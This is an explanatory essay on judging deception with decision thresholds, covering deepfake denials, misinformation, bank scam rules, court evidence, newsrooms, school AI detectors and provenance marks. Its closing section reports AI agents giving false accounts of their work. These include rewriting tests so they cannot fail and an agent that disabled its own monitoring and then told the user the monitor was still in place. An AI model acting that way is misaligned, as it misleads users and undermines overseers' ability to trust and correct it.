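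Many people think cynicism is a sign of intelligence. Stavrova and Ehlebracht, in *The Cynical Genius Illusion*, found this belief in four studies and checked it against data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries. Cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill. Low ability may partly cause their cynicism, because the formula for the best criterion implies that someone who judges people badly and has a lot to lose should lean further towards distrust than someone who judges them well.

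The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed that distrust can also make people worse judges. In his account, people learn to tell the honest from the dishonest by dealing with strangers, so those who avoid strangers do not get that practice. If so, distrust lowers d′ as well as shifting the criterion, and the lower d′ then seems to justify more distrust. Fetchenhauer and colleagues similarly conclude that it is best to be generally trusting but alert to signs of dishonesty.

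### What a false cry of "fake" gains

General distrust of recordings benefits anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured this benefit in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation or the video a deepfake, while others saw no reply. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

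After written reports, the false claim about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the one about opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a false claim. Even people who favoured the other party became more supportive. In the remaining experiment, which also used written reports, a false claim gained more support than an apology and at least as much as a simple denial.

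When people watched videos, only one of four tests showed a benefit. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022 but had made no significant difference in February 2021. Schiff and colleagues suggest that more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or that an election had just strengthened party loyalties. The false claims did not reduce trust in the media, which was already low.

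Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that calling a genuine video a deepfake helped politicians more than apologising did. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine finding it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. They rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated after the deepfake claim.

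Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested the effect of a third party's accusation. They showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, speaking for the European Commission, called for joint action on climate change. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check saying either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake. Both versions made the video seem less credible, and the effect was still present three days later, but neither changed support for the climate policy. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, yet it lowered the video's credibility about as much. The measurements were noisy, though, since two groups that had seen the same material also differed significantly in how credible they found the video.

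| Experiment | Genuine material | Who called it false | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | Written reports | The politician | No reply | More support, by 0.17–0.21 standard deviations |
| Schiff and colleagues | Videos | The politician | No reply | More support in one of four tests |
| Grohmann and colleagues | Videos | The politician | An apology | Leadership rated 1.2 points higher |
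| Hameleers and Marquart | Video | A fake fact-checker | No fact-check | Video less credible, policy support unchanged |

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference. An apology confirms the accusation, so it may have lowered the politicians' ratings. Without a group that saw no reply, nobody can tell how much of the 1.2-point gap came from the deepfake claim and how much from the apology. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.20 points of the gap arose because participants came to see the video as manipulated. That is 0.16 standard deviations, about the size of the effects Schiff and colleagues found with written reports, although the two teams measured different opinions.

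How much a guilty politician gains by falsely denying a video depends on what they would otherwise have done. Grohmann and colleagues argue that before deepfakes, someone caught on video could not plausibly deny it and would usually apologise. If so, the gain from lying includes avoiding the harm an apology would do them. For a politician who would have stayed silent, the smaller effects reported by Schiff and colleagues are a better guide.

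The videos also differed. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe familiar information more readily. They chose American politicians for their German participants partly to avoid this. Slurred speech may also be easier to dismiss than a clear statement, because slowing down a recording can produce it. In the Dutch experiment, the accusation seemed to come from an independent fact-checker, which gave people more reason to believe it than a politician's own denial.

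All of these experiments predate the video generators that make today's most convincing clips. Video may have made lies less effective in 2021 because people thought it was hard to fake. As that belief fades, politicians may gain more by lying about genuine videos. The experiments also tested how audiences respond to lies, not whether deepfakes lead politicians to lie more often, as Rini feared.

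### Rejecting true news and believing false news

For news, a simple model puts both errors on the same scale. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* scores a society by the percentage of all news that is true and believed, minus the percentage that is false and believed. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier assume that 5% of news is misinformation and that people accept 60% of true news and 30% of false news:

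score = 95 × 0.60 − 5 × 0.30 = 57 − 1.5 = 55.5

The highest possible score is 95. People lose 39.5 points, 38 by rejecting true news and 1.5 by believing false news.

If people stopped believing false news entirely, the score would rise by 1.5. If they accepted 61% of true news instead of 60%, it would rise by 0.95. Belief in true news would therefore have to rise by about 1.6 percentage points to improve the score as much as ending all belief in false news. The paper says one point is enough, but by this formula that is true only if misinformation makes up less than about 3.2% of news. The correction barely weakens the argument, because 1.6 points is still a very small change.

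The result also holds under less favourable assumptions. If people accepted 90% of false news, ending that belief would do as much good as raising belief in true news by about 4.7 points. In another version of the model, people who believed misinformation went on to reject more true news, and most of the damage came from rejecting true news.

The score counts the harm of believing a false story as equal to the benefit of believing a true one. Suppose instead that the harm counts k times as much. Ending all belief in false news is then worth 1.5k, and the table shows how large k must be for this to exceed the gain from various increases in belief in true news.

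| Increase in belief in true news | Gain in score | Ending false belief is worth more if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 5 points | 4.75 | 3.2 |
| 10 points | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 40 points, so that people believe all true news | 38 | 25 |

No real intervention could end all belief in false news, so it is more useful to compare equal changes. If 5% of stories are false, and believing a false story does k times as much harm as rejecting a true one, then reducing belief in false news by one percentage point is worth 0.05k and increasing belief in true news by one point is worth 0.95. The two are equal when k is 19, which is also the odds that a story is true. A warning that lowers belief in both kinds of news by one point is therefore worthwhile only if k is more than 19.

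Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility of extraordinarily damaging falsehoods, but they defend giving true and false stories equal weight. They cite evidence that much misinformation, including false stories about COVID-19 and politics, has had minimal effects. They also argue that for every false story there could be a true one that counters it. If believing that a medicine is poisonous would do great harm, believing the correction would do equally great good, so both should get the larger weight.

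The argument about corrections only partly works. If five of every 100 stories are false and five others correct them, the remaining 90 keep their ordinary weight. Raising belief in true news by one point is then worth 0.90 + 0.05k, which is always more than the 0.05k gained by reducing belief in false news by one point, so the argument holds for equal changes. But ending all false belief is still worth 1.5k. If k is 25, belief in true news would have to rise by about 17 points to match that, so a small rise in trust is no longer enough.

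The defence also assumes that people see the correction in time and that believing it undoes the harm. A true story about voice cloning will not return money that a grandmother has already wired to a scammer. A reader who rejects a true report of a football result, by contrast, loses almost nothing. A few false beliefs may do most of the harm, which would not be visible in an average over all news.

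For urgent requests for money, the same arithmetic favours suspicion. If one request in five is fabricated, the break-even value of k is 4. In the grandmother's case, the hypothetical losses are $20,000 if she is deceived and $200 if she refuses a genuine request, so k is 100. If she can't call back, she should refuse. The model's case for trust applies to ordinary news, where misinformation is rare and most errors in either direction do little harm.

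The acceptance rates are also uncertain. In *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) base them mainly on experiments in which researchers picked the headlines by hand. An analysis of 297 headlines found that people accepted 61% of true news and 25% of fake news. Godel and colleagues, who used an algorithm to find popular recent stories from low-quality sources, found rates of 57% for true news and 37% for fake news.

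All these experiments asked people to judge the news, which may make them more suspicious than usual. If people reject far less than 40% of true news in daily life, the 38-point loss from distrust is an overestimate, and increasing trust would help less. The break-even value of 19 would not change, because it depends only on how common misinformation is.

### Who bears each cost

A small number of people bear much of the financial cost of deception. Older adults accounted for $352 million (39%) of the $893 million in AI-related losses, according to AARP. Deception also harms others, because money from one victim can fund the next scam, and people who believe a false story may pass it on.

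Distrust often harms someone other than the person who doubts, such as the grandson left in jail. When voters dismiss a genuine video, the politician keeps their support, the witness who filmed it loses credibility, and the public loses a way to hold the politician to account.

Being distrusted also hurts in itself, and how much it hurts depends on how the other person shows distrust. In *The Detrimental Effects of No Trust*, Schutter, van Dijk and colleagues (2021) told participants that another player had not let them divide some money. Participants felt worse, and thought worse of the other player, when that player had taken the choice away than when the player had not offered it, even though the payoffs were the same. Likewise, a grandson may mind less if his grandmother calls back everyone who asks her for money than if she does it only when she suspects him.

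## Thresholds for banks, courts, newsrooms and schools

Institutions judge many items of the same kind, so they can set one threshold for all of them, measure the results and adjust it. They can also influence who bears the consequences of each kind of error, which affects how careful everyone else is.

### Banks

In what British regulators call an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks a bank's customers into sending the money themselves, for example by posing as a relative or a builder. The bank can't detect the scam by confirming that the customer placed the order, so it has to judge whether somebody has lied to the customer.

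A scam the bank misses can take a customer's savings. A false alarm delays a genuine payment, which usually does little harm but can be serious for someone about to buy a house. The bank loses little from a missed scam unless the rules require it to reimburse the customer.

Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to reimburse eligible victims of domestic authorised push payment (APP) scams up to £85,000 per claim, with the bank that received the money paying half. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Practical insights for consumers and firms* explains that the split gives receiving banks a reason to stop fraudsters from holding accounts with them.

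A bank's threshold for holding payments depends partly on who bears the losses. Suppose that holding a genuine payment of £5,000 does £25 worth of harm in staff time and inconvenience. If the bank counted everyone's losses, it should hold any such payment with more than a 0.5% chance of being a scam (25/5,025). Now suppose the sending bank must repay half the loss from a scam and counts only its own money. If it bore the whole £25, it would hold payments only above a 1% chance. If the customer bore £20 of the £25, the bank's threshold would fall to 0.2%, and it would hold too many payments. A bank that repaid nothing would have no financial reason to hold any payment.

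A bank can check a suspicious payment by delaying it and asking questions. Under *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, a bank may hold a payment for up to four business days to contact the customer or someone else who can help, such as the police. To do so, it needs an objective factual basis for suspecting fraud. An unusual payment meets the lower threshold for asking questions, but does not by itself justify a delay. The bank must cover interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment, so customers still bear some of the harm from false alarms.

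A bank or business can also require staff to call back on a known number before making any payment above a set value. By the earlier rule for checks, a call is worthwhile when the amount multiplied by the chance of fraud exceeds the cost of calling. If a call costs £10 and one ordinary invoice in 2,000 is fabricated, the firm should call about invoices above £20,000. If one in 50 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fabricated, it should call about requests involving more than £500.

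The £85,000 cap on reimbursement gives customers a reason to check large payments themselves. PSR (2024) expected the cap to cover 99.8% of scams in full, but only 90% of the money lost. Someone who sends a £300,000 house payment to a fraudster could still lose £215,000.

### Whether the British rules worked

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year of compulsory reimbursement with 2023. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and banks repaid 65% of losses, up from 54%. Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, leaving a net benefit of £17–29 million a year.

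That net benefit does not account for delays to genuine payments. Frontier Economics found that the extra friction fell mainly on riskier payments and found no sign that people were using fast payments less. But if each needless intervention did £10 of harm, between 1.7 and 2.9 million of them a year would cancel the benefit.

It is also hard to know how much of the fall the rules caused, because they applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms that started with the most, as one would expect if the rules worked. However, firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

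Some criminals may have moved to payments that the rules do not cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Together these increases exceed the £73 million fall, but subtracting them from it would be misleading because the main figures already include many of the cryptocurrency scams, which were growing before the rules began.

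Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose 22% year on year to £316 million in the first half of 2026. These figures come from the trade body UK Finance, which counts scams when banks close the claims, whereas the evaluation counts them when they happened. Some of the increase may therefore reflect older investment scams that victims took a long time to notice. The increase could also mean that the early improvement did not last.

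According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026), the regulator has seen no evidence that expecting a refund has made customers significantly more careless, as some had feared. In a January 2025 survey cited by Frontier Economics, only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, so few could have relied on it.

### Courts

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see a recording, and the jury decides how far to believe it. The jury can reject a fake that the judge admits, although a fake it believes may help to convict an innocent person. But it cannot make up for the exclusion of a genuine recording, which may be one side's best evidence. This is a reason to set a low threshold for admission, as US federal courts do. Under Rule 901, the side offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find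 that it is what that side says it is.

Courts can use checks that viewers at home lack. They can question under oath the person who made a recording, examine the phone and the original file, and compare the recording with other evidence.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the US federal rules, decided in May that deepfakes do not yet justify a new rule. It noted that courts had met few examples, and that only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with the issue. But it has drafted a Rule 901(c) to keep in reserve, with two steps:

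| Step | Who must act | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The side that says AI fabricated the item | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it |
| 2 | The side offering the item | That it is more likely than not authentic |

If the first side fails at step 1, the ordinary low standard applies. If it succeeds, a witness who recognises the voice on a recording usually won't be enough at step 2, because a good clone could fool the witness too.

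The committee is also drafting a Rule 707 for openly AI-made evidence, such as a facial-recognition match. The side offering such evidence would normally need an expert to explain why it is reliable. The rule would presumably also cover results from deepfake-detection software offered without an expert. After mixed public comments, the committee revised the draft and decided to consult specialists before going further.

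Neither rule is in force, and they may never be adopted. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rules are needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group that campaigns on litigation rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Canada has chosen to issue guidance for judges instead. Its judicial council updated its advice on AI tools and deepfakes in October, Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*.

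The count of 15 judges is weak evidence that fakes are rare in court, because a judge can report only the fakes that somebody noticed. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a Texas case in which a fabricated recording that an informant gave the government led to a person's indictment. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recording.

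### Who should have to prove what

A party that could force an inquiry just by saying "deepfake" would have reason to say it about every damaging recording, genuine or not. The objection would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the judge could learn almost nothing from it. Requiring some evidence before an inquiry makes an objection informative and saves honest parties the expense of defending every video they offer.

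Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, reach the same conclusion by assuming the worst case, in which nobody can ever tell a fake from a genuine recording by examining it. They imagine a trial about a car crash that a stranger happened to record while filming her dog doing a trick. She testifies that she did not alter the video, and she brings the phone that still holds it. AI could have made an identical video, but she has no reason to fabricate one and lie about it under oath for people she doesn't know. The mere possibility of fabrication should not keep her video out of evidence. Courts in Illinois and Virginia have already rejected challenges based only on that possibility.

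Some scholars would exclude all recordings that AI could have faked, or all those without a witness to vouch for them. Diamantis and colleagues compare a blanket ban to old rules that barred whole classes of witnesses because they might lie, but still let others testify. They argue that if courts ever exclude recordings in this way, the ban should cover only those from people with a plausible motive to lie under oath.

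The hardest case for the draft rule is an innocent person facing a perfect fake. She cannot point to a flaw, because there is none. She may be able to show that her phone was elsewhere, or that the person who supplied the recording will not hand over the original. The draft does not specify whether her sworn and specific denial would be enough. There is a good argument that it should be, since lying under oath exposes her to a perjury charge and is therefore riskier than having her lawyer object. But a criminal defendant may have other reasons not to testify, so a fair first step would also let the defence inspect the original file and device before it has to produce any evidence.

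The second step also sets a threshold, since excluding a recording unless it is "more likely than not" authentic means excluding it when the chance of fabrication reaches 50%. By the formula for thresholds, 50% is best only if admitting a fake and excluding a genuine recording do equal harm. If admitting a fake were ten times as harmful, the judge should exclude the recording at 9%. But the jury can still reject a fake, which reduces the harm of admitting it and is an argument for a threshold closer to 50%.

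Diamantis and colleagues think jurors should bring everyday scepticism into court, and will ask for more supporting evidence. They are not worried that jurors might come to distrust recordings in general. The committee is more cautious, and points out in its draft note that judges can already stop lawyers from encouraging baseless doubt. One court refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easily text messages can be faked, because he had nothing to connect the demonstration to his own case. A federal court in New York overturned a judgment after the defence lawyer had called the other side's videos "manufactured" without basis.

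### Synthetic evidence in small disputes

Most disputes over pictures concern refunds, insurance claims and damaged parcels. They never reach a jury, and a shop assistant or claims handler often decides them. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how well people and AI models can tell whether such pictures are real. They collected 200 real photographs of things like dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators recreate each one. 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten AI-generated pictures.

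Participants were right 65% of the time when they gave an answer. The d′ and c values in the table come from applying the standard formulas to the average rates. The last row uses the false-alarm rate for all real photographs.

| Pictures | Fakes recognised | Real pictures rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 36% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Receipts and lists | 71% | 51% | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Damaged electronics | 57% | 31% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
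| Fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 36% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

People could recognise Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures slightly better than chance. Tan and colleagues describe the result for this generator as no better than chance because it is close to 50%, but people called only 36% of real pictures fake. A forger would probably do better than the experiment suggests, because the researchers used each generator's first picture instead of choosing the best of several.

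Participants rejected half of the real receipts, often citing creases, warping or uneven text, all of which are normal on thermal paper. Taking longer did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longest on the pictures they could not decide about.

Four AI models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, made the opposite mistake. They rejected no real photographs but recognised only 32–58% of the fakes. On pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, they recognised an average of 6%. A verdict of "fake" from one of these models is therefore much stronger evidence than a verdict of "real". If 10% of a claims handler's pictures were fakes from that generator, a verdict of "real" would lower the chance of a fake only to about 9.5%. These models date from late 2025, and some newer ones err more towards calling real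 pictures fake, as the portrait test showed.

Asking several models helps less than it seems to because they tend to miss the same fakes. All four missed 39% of them, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People's errors overlapped less with the models' errors. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models accepted it. But on 15% of pictures, most people and most models were wrong, so no combination of their verdicts would have been reliable.

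A claims handler can do better by checking something other than the picture. A shop can compare a receipt with its own sales records, which is more reliable than studying the creases in a photo of it. It can also ask the customer to return the broken item. For a £5 refund, these checks may not be worth the trouble, and the shop may do best to pay everyone and limit how often one account can claim.

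### Newsrooms

A newsroom judges clips, photographs and documents, often from people it does not know. If it publishes a fake, it can harm the people shown, mislead its audience and damage its own reputation. If it rejects or delays genuine material, its audience goes without the news and an honest witness goes unheard. Most of the harm from either mistake falls on people outside the newsroom. During a delay, a competitor may also publish first, which matters a great deal to the newsroom but does the public little harm.

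The main check is to confirm the claim through an independent source. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and share prices briefly dipped. The local fire department soon said there had been no explosion. A reporter could have learned this with one phone call, without examining the picture.

The absence of other footage can also be evidence of fabrication, depending on the place. Suppose a real explosion in a city centre has a 95% chance of producing a second, independent video within ten minutes, and a fabricated one has a 5% chance. If no second video appears in that time, the odds of fabrication rise by a factor of 19 (95/5). In a remote village, a real explosion might have only a 10% chance of producing a second video. The factor is then only about 1.06 (95/90), so an editor should not hold the lack of other footage against the person who sent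 the clip.

An editor also has to decide when to stop checking. Suppose a clip has a 10% chance of being fabricated, publishing a fake would do 50 times as much harm as delaying a genuine clip by an hour, and each hour of checking exposes 60% of the remaining fakes.

| Hours already spent | Chance of a fake | Expected benefit of another hour | Expected cost of another hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.0 | 0.90 |
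| 1 | 4.3% | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The benefit of checking is the chance of a fake × 60% × 50, and the downside is the chance that the clip is genuine. The editor should check for two hours and then publish. If checking stops making progress sooner, the editor has to choose then between publishing and rejecting the clip.

For a clip that seems to show a chemical leak, each hour's delay might do 20 times as much harm, and on these figures the editor should not wait at all. But the newsroom can warn people without publishing the clip. It can call the emergency services and report what they say, then add the clip later if it proves genuine. A sensible rule is therefore to require one independent source for any clip from a stranger, to base the time allowed for checking on how much a delay would harm the public, and to tell the audience what the newsroom has confirmed and how.

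### Schools

A school has to judge whether a student wrote an essay or had AI write it. Missing an AI-written essay gives one student an undeserved mark and is unfair to the others. For a single essay, a false accusation is usually much worse, because an honest student can lose a grade, a scholarship or a place at the school, and few students can prove that they wrote something alone.

Many schools use software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Published false-alarm rates vary enormously:

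- Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, has put its rate below 1% for whole documents.
- OpenAI's own detector, which the company withdrew in 2023, wrongly flagged 9% of human texts and caught only 26% of AI-written ones.
- Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 that seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers.
- Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in 2025 that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no false alarms on longer passages.

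Detectors have clearly improved, but the error rate can still be high for some students even when the average is low. Writing models have also changed since these tests.

If few students cheat, many of those accused can be innocent even when the detector's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, AI wrote 20 of the essays, and the detector catches 80% of those. It flags 16 AI-written essays. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 10 of the 980 honest essays, so about 10 of the 26 accused students, or 38%, are innocent. The table shows this share for other rates.

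| False-alarm rate | Innocent share of the accused if 2% cheat | Innocent share of the accused if 20% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 38% | 5% |
| 4% | 71% | 17% |
| 9% | 85% | 31% |

A school rarely knows which column applies, and it judges the same students repeatedly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest student who hands in 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one accusation if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors may fall repeatedly on the same few students because of how they write, and teachers may mistake the repeated alarms for independent evidence.

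A teacher has better checks than a detector, such as talking to the student about the essay, looking at earlier drafts or comparing it with work written in class. Talking for ten minutes with each of the 26 flagged students takes a little over four hours, which is little time to spend to avoid punishing ten innocent ones. A school should therefore never punish anyone on a detector's score alone. It can use a flag to start a conversation, as a British bank can use an unusual payment to start an inquiry. For work that counts heavily towards a final grade, it can have every student write under supervision or answer questions about the work, which makes the detector unnecessary.

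### What a provenance mark proves

All four kinds of institution would find their job easier if files carried a reliable record of their origin. The best-known system for this is C2PA, an industry standard that attaches signed "Content Credentials" to a file. For a photograph, it works roughly like this:

1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone changes the picture.
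2. It writes a record containing the hash and details such as the device and time, and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the camera's maker.
3. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

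A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the last signature, and that whoever controlled the key signed the statements attached to it. It does not show that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged event or a screen. The system also depends on the security of every device. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera had not taken.

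The more genuine pictures carry a valid camera signature, the more strongly a missing one suggests fabrication. Suppose 2% of pictures are fabricated and forgers give 0.1% of their fakes a valid signature.

| Genuine pictures with a valid signature | Chance of a fake if the signature is missing | Chance of a fake if the signature is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 0.004% |
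| 90% | 17% | 0.002% |
| 99% | 67% | 0.002% |

When few genuine pictures carry signatures, a missing one is almost no evidence of fabrication. It becomes a serious warning only when nearly all genuine pictures still have their signatures when they reach the viewer. Many apps remove signatures when people share pictures, so the proportion in the first column can stay low even after most new cameras support the standard.

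Even at 90%, a picture without a signature is much more likely to be genuine than fabricated. Unsigned pictures will often come from people with old phones, or from witnesses who removed the record to protect themselves. Rejecting every unsigned picture would silence these people, so a court or newsroom would do better to ask them for other evidence.

Watermarks on AI-generated content work the other way round. An image generator can hide a pattern in the pixels that matching software can later detect, as with Google's SynthID. If the watermark is there, the generator very probably made or edited the picture, but as with labels, that doesn't make the picture deceptive.

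A missing watermark will remain weak evidence that content is genuine, however many companies adopt watermarking, because forgers want to avoid watermarks and can choose their own tools. Tan and colleagues point out that people can run some generators on their own computers without adding a watermark, and can remove an existing one by having another model slightly repaint the picture. Camera signatures are different, because honest photographers have a reason to keep them.

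The European Union now requires marks of this second kind. Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. A 2026 amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for generators already on the market. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must also disclose that AI made or altered them. They must do the same for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception covers much of what newsrooms publish. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

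The labelling duties will mark a lot of honest content, which will help people who want to know how a picture was made. They will do less against fraud, because a criminal who imitates a grandson to steal money is already breaking a more serious law and won't label the call.

### When forgers react

So far the share of fakes has been fixed, but forgers respond to how often people check. Suppose that a forger gains G if nobody checks and loses F if a check catches the fake. If a share r of items is checked at random, the forger's expected gain is:

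(1 − r) × G − r × F

Forging stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which means that:

r ≥ G / (G + F)

A student might value a better mark at 1 and count the punishment for cheating as a loss of 9. Questioning a random 10% of students about their essays is then enough to deter cheating, if the questions always reveal it. If they reveal only 70% of cases, the school has to question about 14% of students (10% / 0.7). More generally, if a check catches a share d of fakes, the required rate is G / [d × (G + F)], where G is the gain from an undetected fake and F is the loss from being caught. If that rate exceeds 100%, even checking everything won't deter forgers, although it will still stop the fakes it catches.

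The potential loss makes a large difference to the required rate:

| Forger | G | F | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who fakes a receipt and could lose a job | £50 | £20,000 | 0.25% |
| Customer who fakes a refund claim and could lose an account | £50 | £10 | 83% |
| Anonymous caller abroad | £10,000 | £1 | 99.99% |

Random checks work on people whom the institution can identify and punish, but they hardly deter an anonymous forger abroad, for whom F is close to zero. A firm that receives high-value requests from strangers therefore has to check all of them. It can also try to raise F for someone within reach. A foreign scammer often needs a local accomplice to receive the money in an account, and that accomplice can lose the account and face prosecution. A receiving bank that must pay half the victim's loss has a reason to find these accounts.

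Each attempt also costs the forger some amount k, whether or not anyone checks, which lowers the required rate to (G − k) / (G + F). Suppose one unchecked call in 1,000 succeeds and brings in £10,000, so G is £10 per call. If each call takes £2 worth of a scammer's time and F is zero, checking 80% of requests makes the scam unprofitable. If an AI system can make the call for 2p, the required rate rises to 99.8%. Cheap automation can therefore defeat a checking policy that used to work, even if the fakes are no more convincing than before.

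Forgers also adapt to the threshold. If a firm calls back about every invoice above £20,000, a criminal who learns this will send several for £19,000. The firm can apply the limit to the total it owes each new account and make unannounced checks on a random share of smaller payments. The random checks will not deter a forger with nothing to lose, but they will show the firm whether fakes have become common enough to justify a lower limit.

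### Checks that accuse nobody

A fixed procedure also makes checking less awkward. An employee who gets an urgent call from the chief executive may hesitate to hang up and call back, because doing so seems to accuse the boss of being an impostor. If the firm requires a call back for every payment above £20,000, the employee is following a rule and nobody has a reason to take offence.

A check avoids implying suspicion only if staff don't choose whom to check by judging the person. If a bank questions only customers who seem confused, or a teacher questions only students whose essays seem too good, being questioned is a sign of being suspected. A bank can instead check every transaction above a certain amount, and a school can have a computer pick students at random, so that honest and dishonest people are equally likely to be checked.

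If the rule exempted important people, a scammer would claim to be one of them. The chief executive should therefore tell staff in advance to call back every time, and should thank the first employee who delays one of the chief executive's own requests to do so.

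## When an AI system reports on its own work

A programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run software, to fix a bug. The agent reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. The programmer has to decide whether to rely on this report, which would read the same if it were false.

### Wrong answers and false accounts

An AI system can make an honest error, in which the work or a claim about the world is wrong but the system describes accurately what it did. It can also give a false account, which misstates what it did. The two need different checks, as three agents that all write "all tests pass" can illustrate:

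| What the agent did | What is wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests, which do not cover the fault | The repair, although the report is accurate | Trying the program on a new case |
| Ran no tests | The account of the work | Running the tests |
| Rewrote the tests so that they could not fail | The report is literally true but misleading | Comparing the tests with the originals |

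Rerunning the tests would not expose the third agent, because it has altered them. The programmer would be in the same position as a grandmother who tries to verify a caller by dialing a number the caller gave her.

An AI system that cites a non-existent paper says something false about the world, and if it also claims to have read the paper, it gives a false account of its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats these two problems separately. One chapter covers hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and a section elsewhere covers deceptive interactions with users, including tests on coding and on a broken search tool.

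In October 2026, OpenAI found that one of its AI agents had given a false account of its work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent was migrating a program and removed a connection to a monitoring system to match a reference version. It later falsely told the user that the monitor was still in place. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a user who believed the agent would have been misled. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not consider the incident one of its most severe.

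### Why confident wording proves little

A language model can write fluent, detailed text whether or not it ran any tests, so fluency has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Stated confidence could be more useful evidence if models expressed more doubt when they were more likely to be wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people in the United States read a model's written explanations and estimate whether its answers were right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had calculated for each possible answer, which users normally don't see.

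The models' hidden probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 75–78% of comparisons. People's estimates were higher for the right answer in only 59–60%, and guessing would give 50%. If both sets of estimates follow bell curves, d′ is about 1.0 for the hidden probabilities and 0.3 for people. The hidden probabilities contained usable information about the models' errors, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

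People also overestimated the accuracy of the models' multiple-choice answers. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain, so people might overestimate accuracy less on easier questions.

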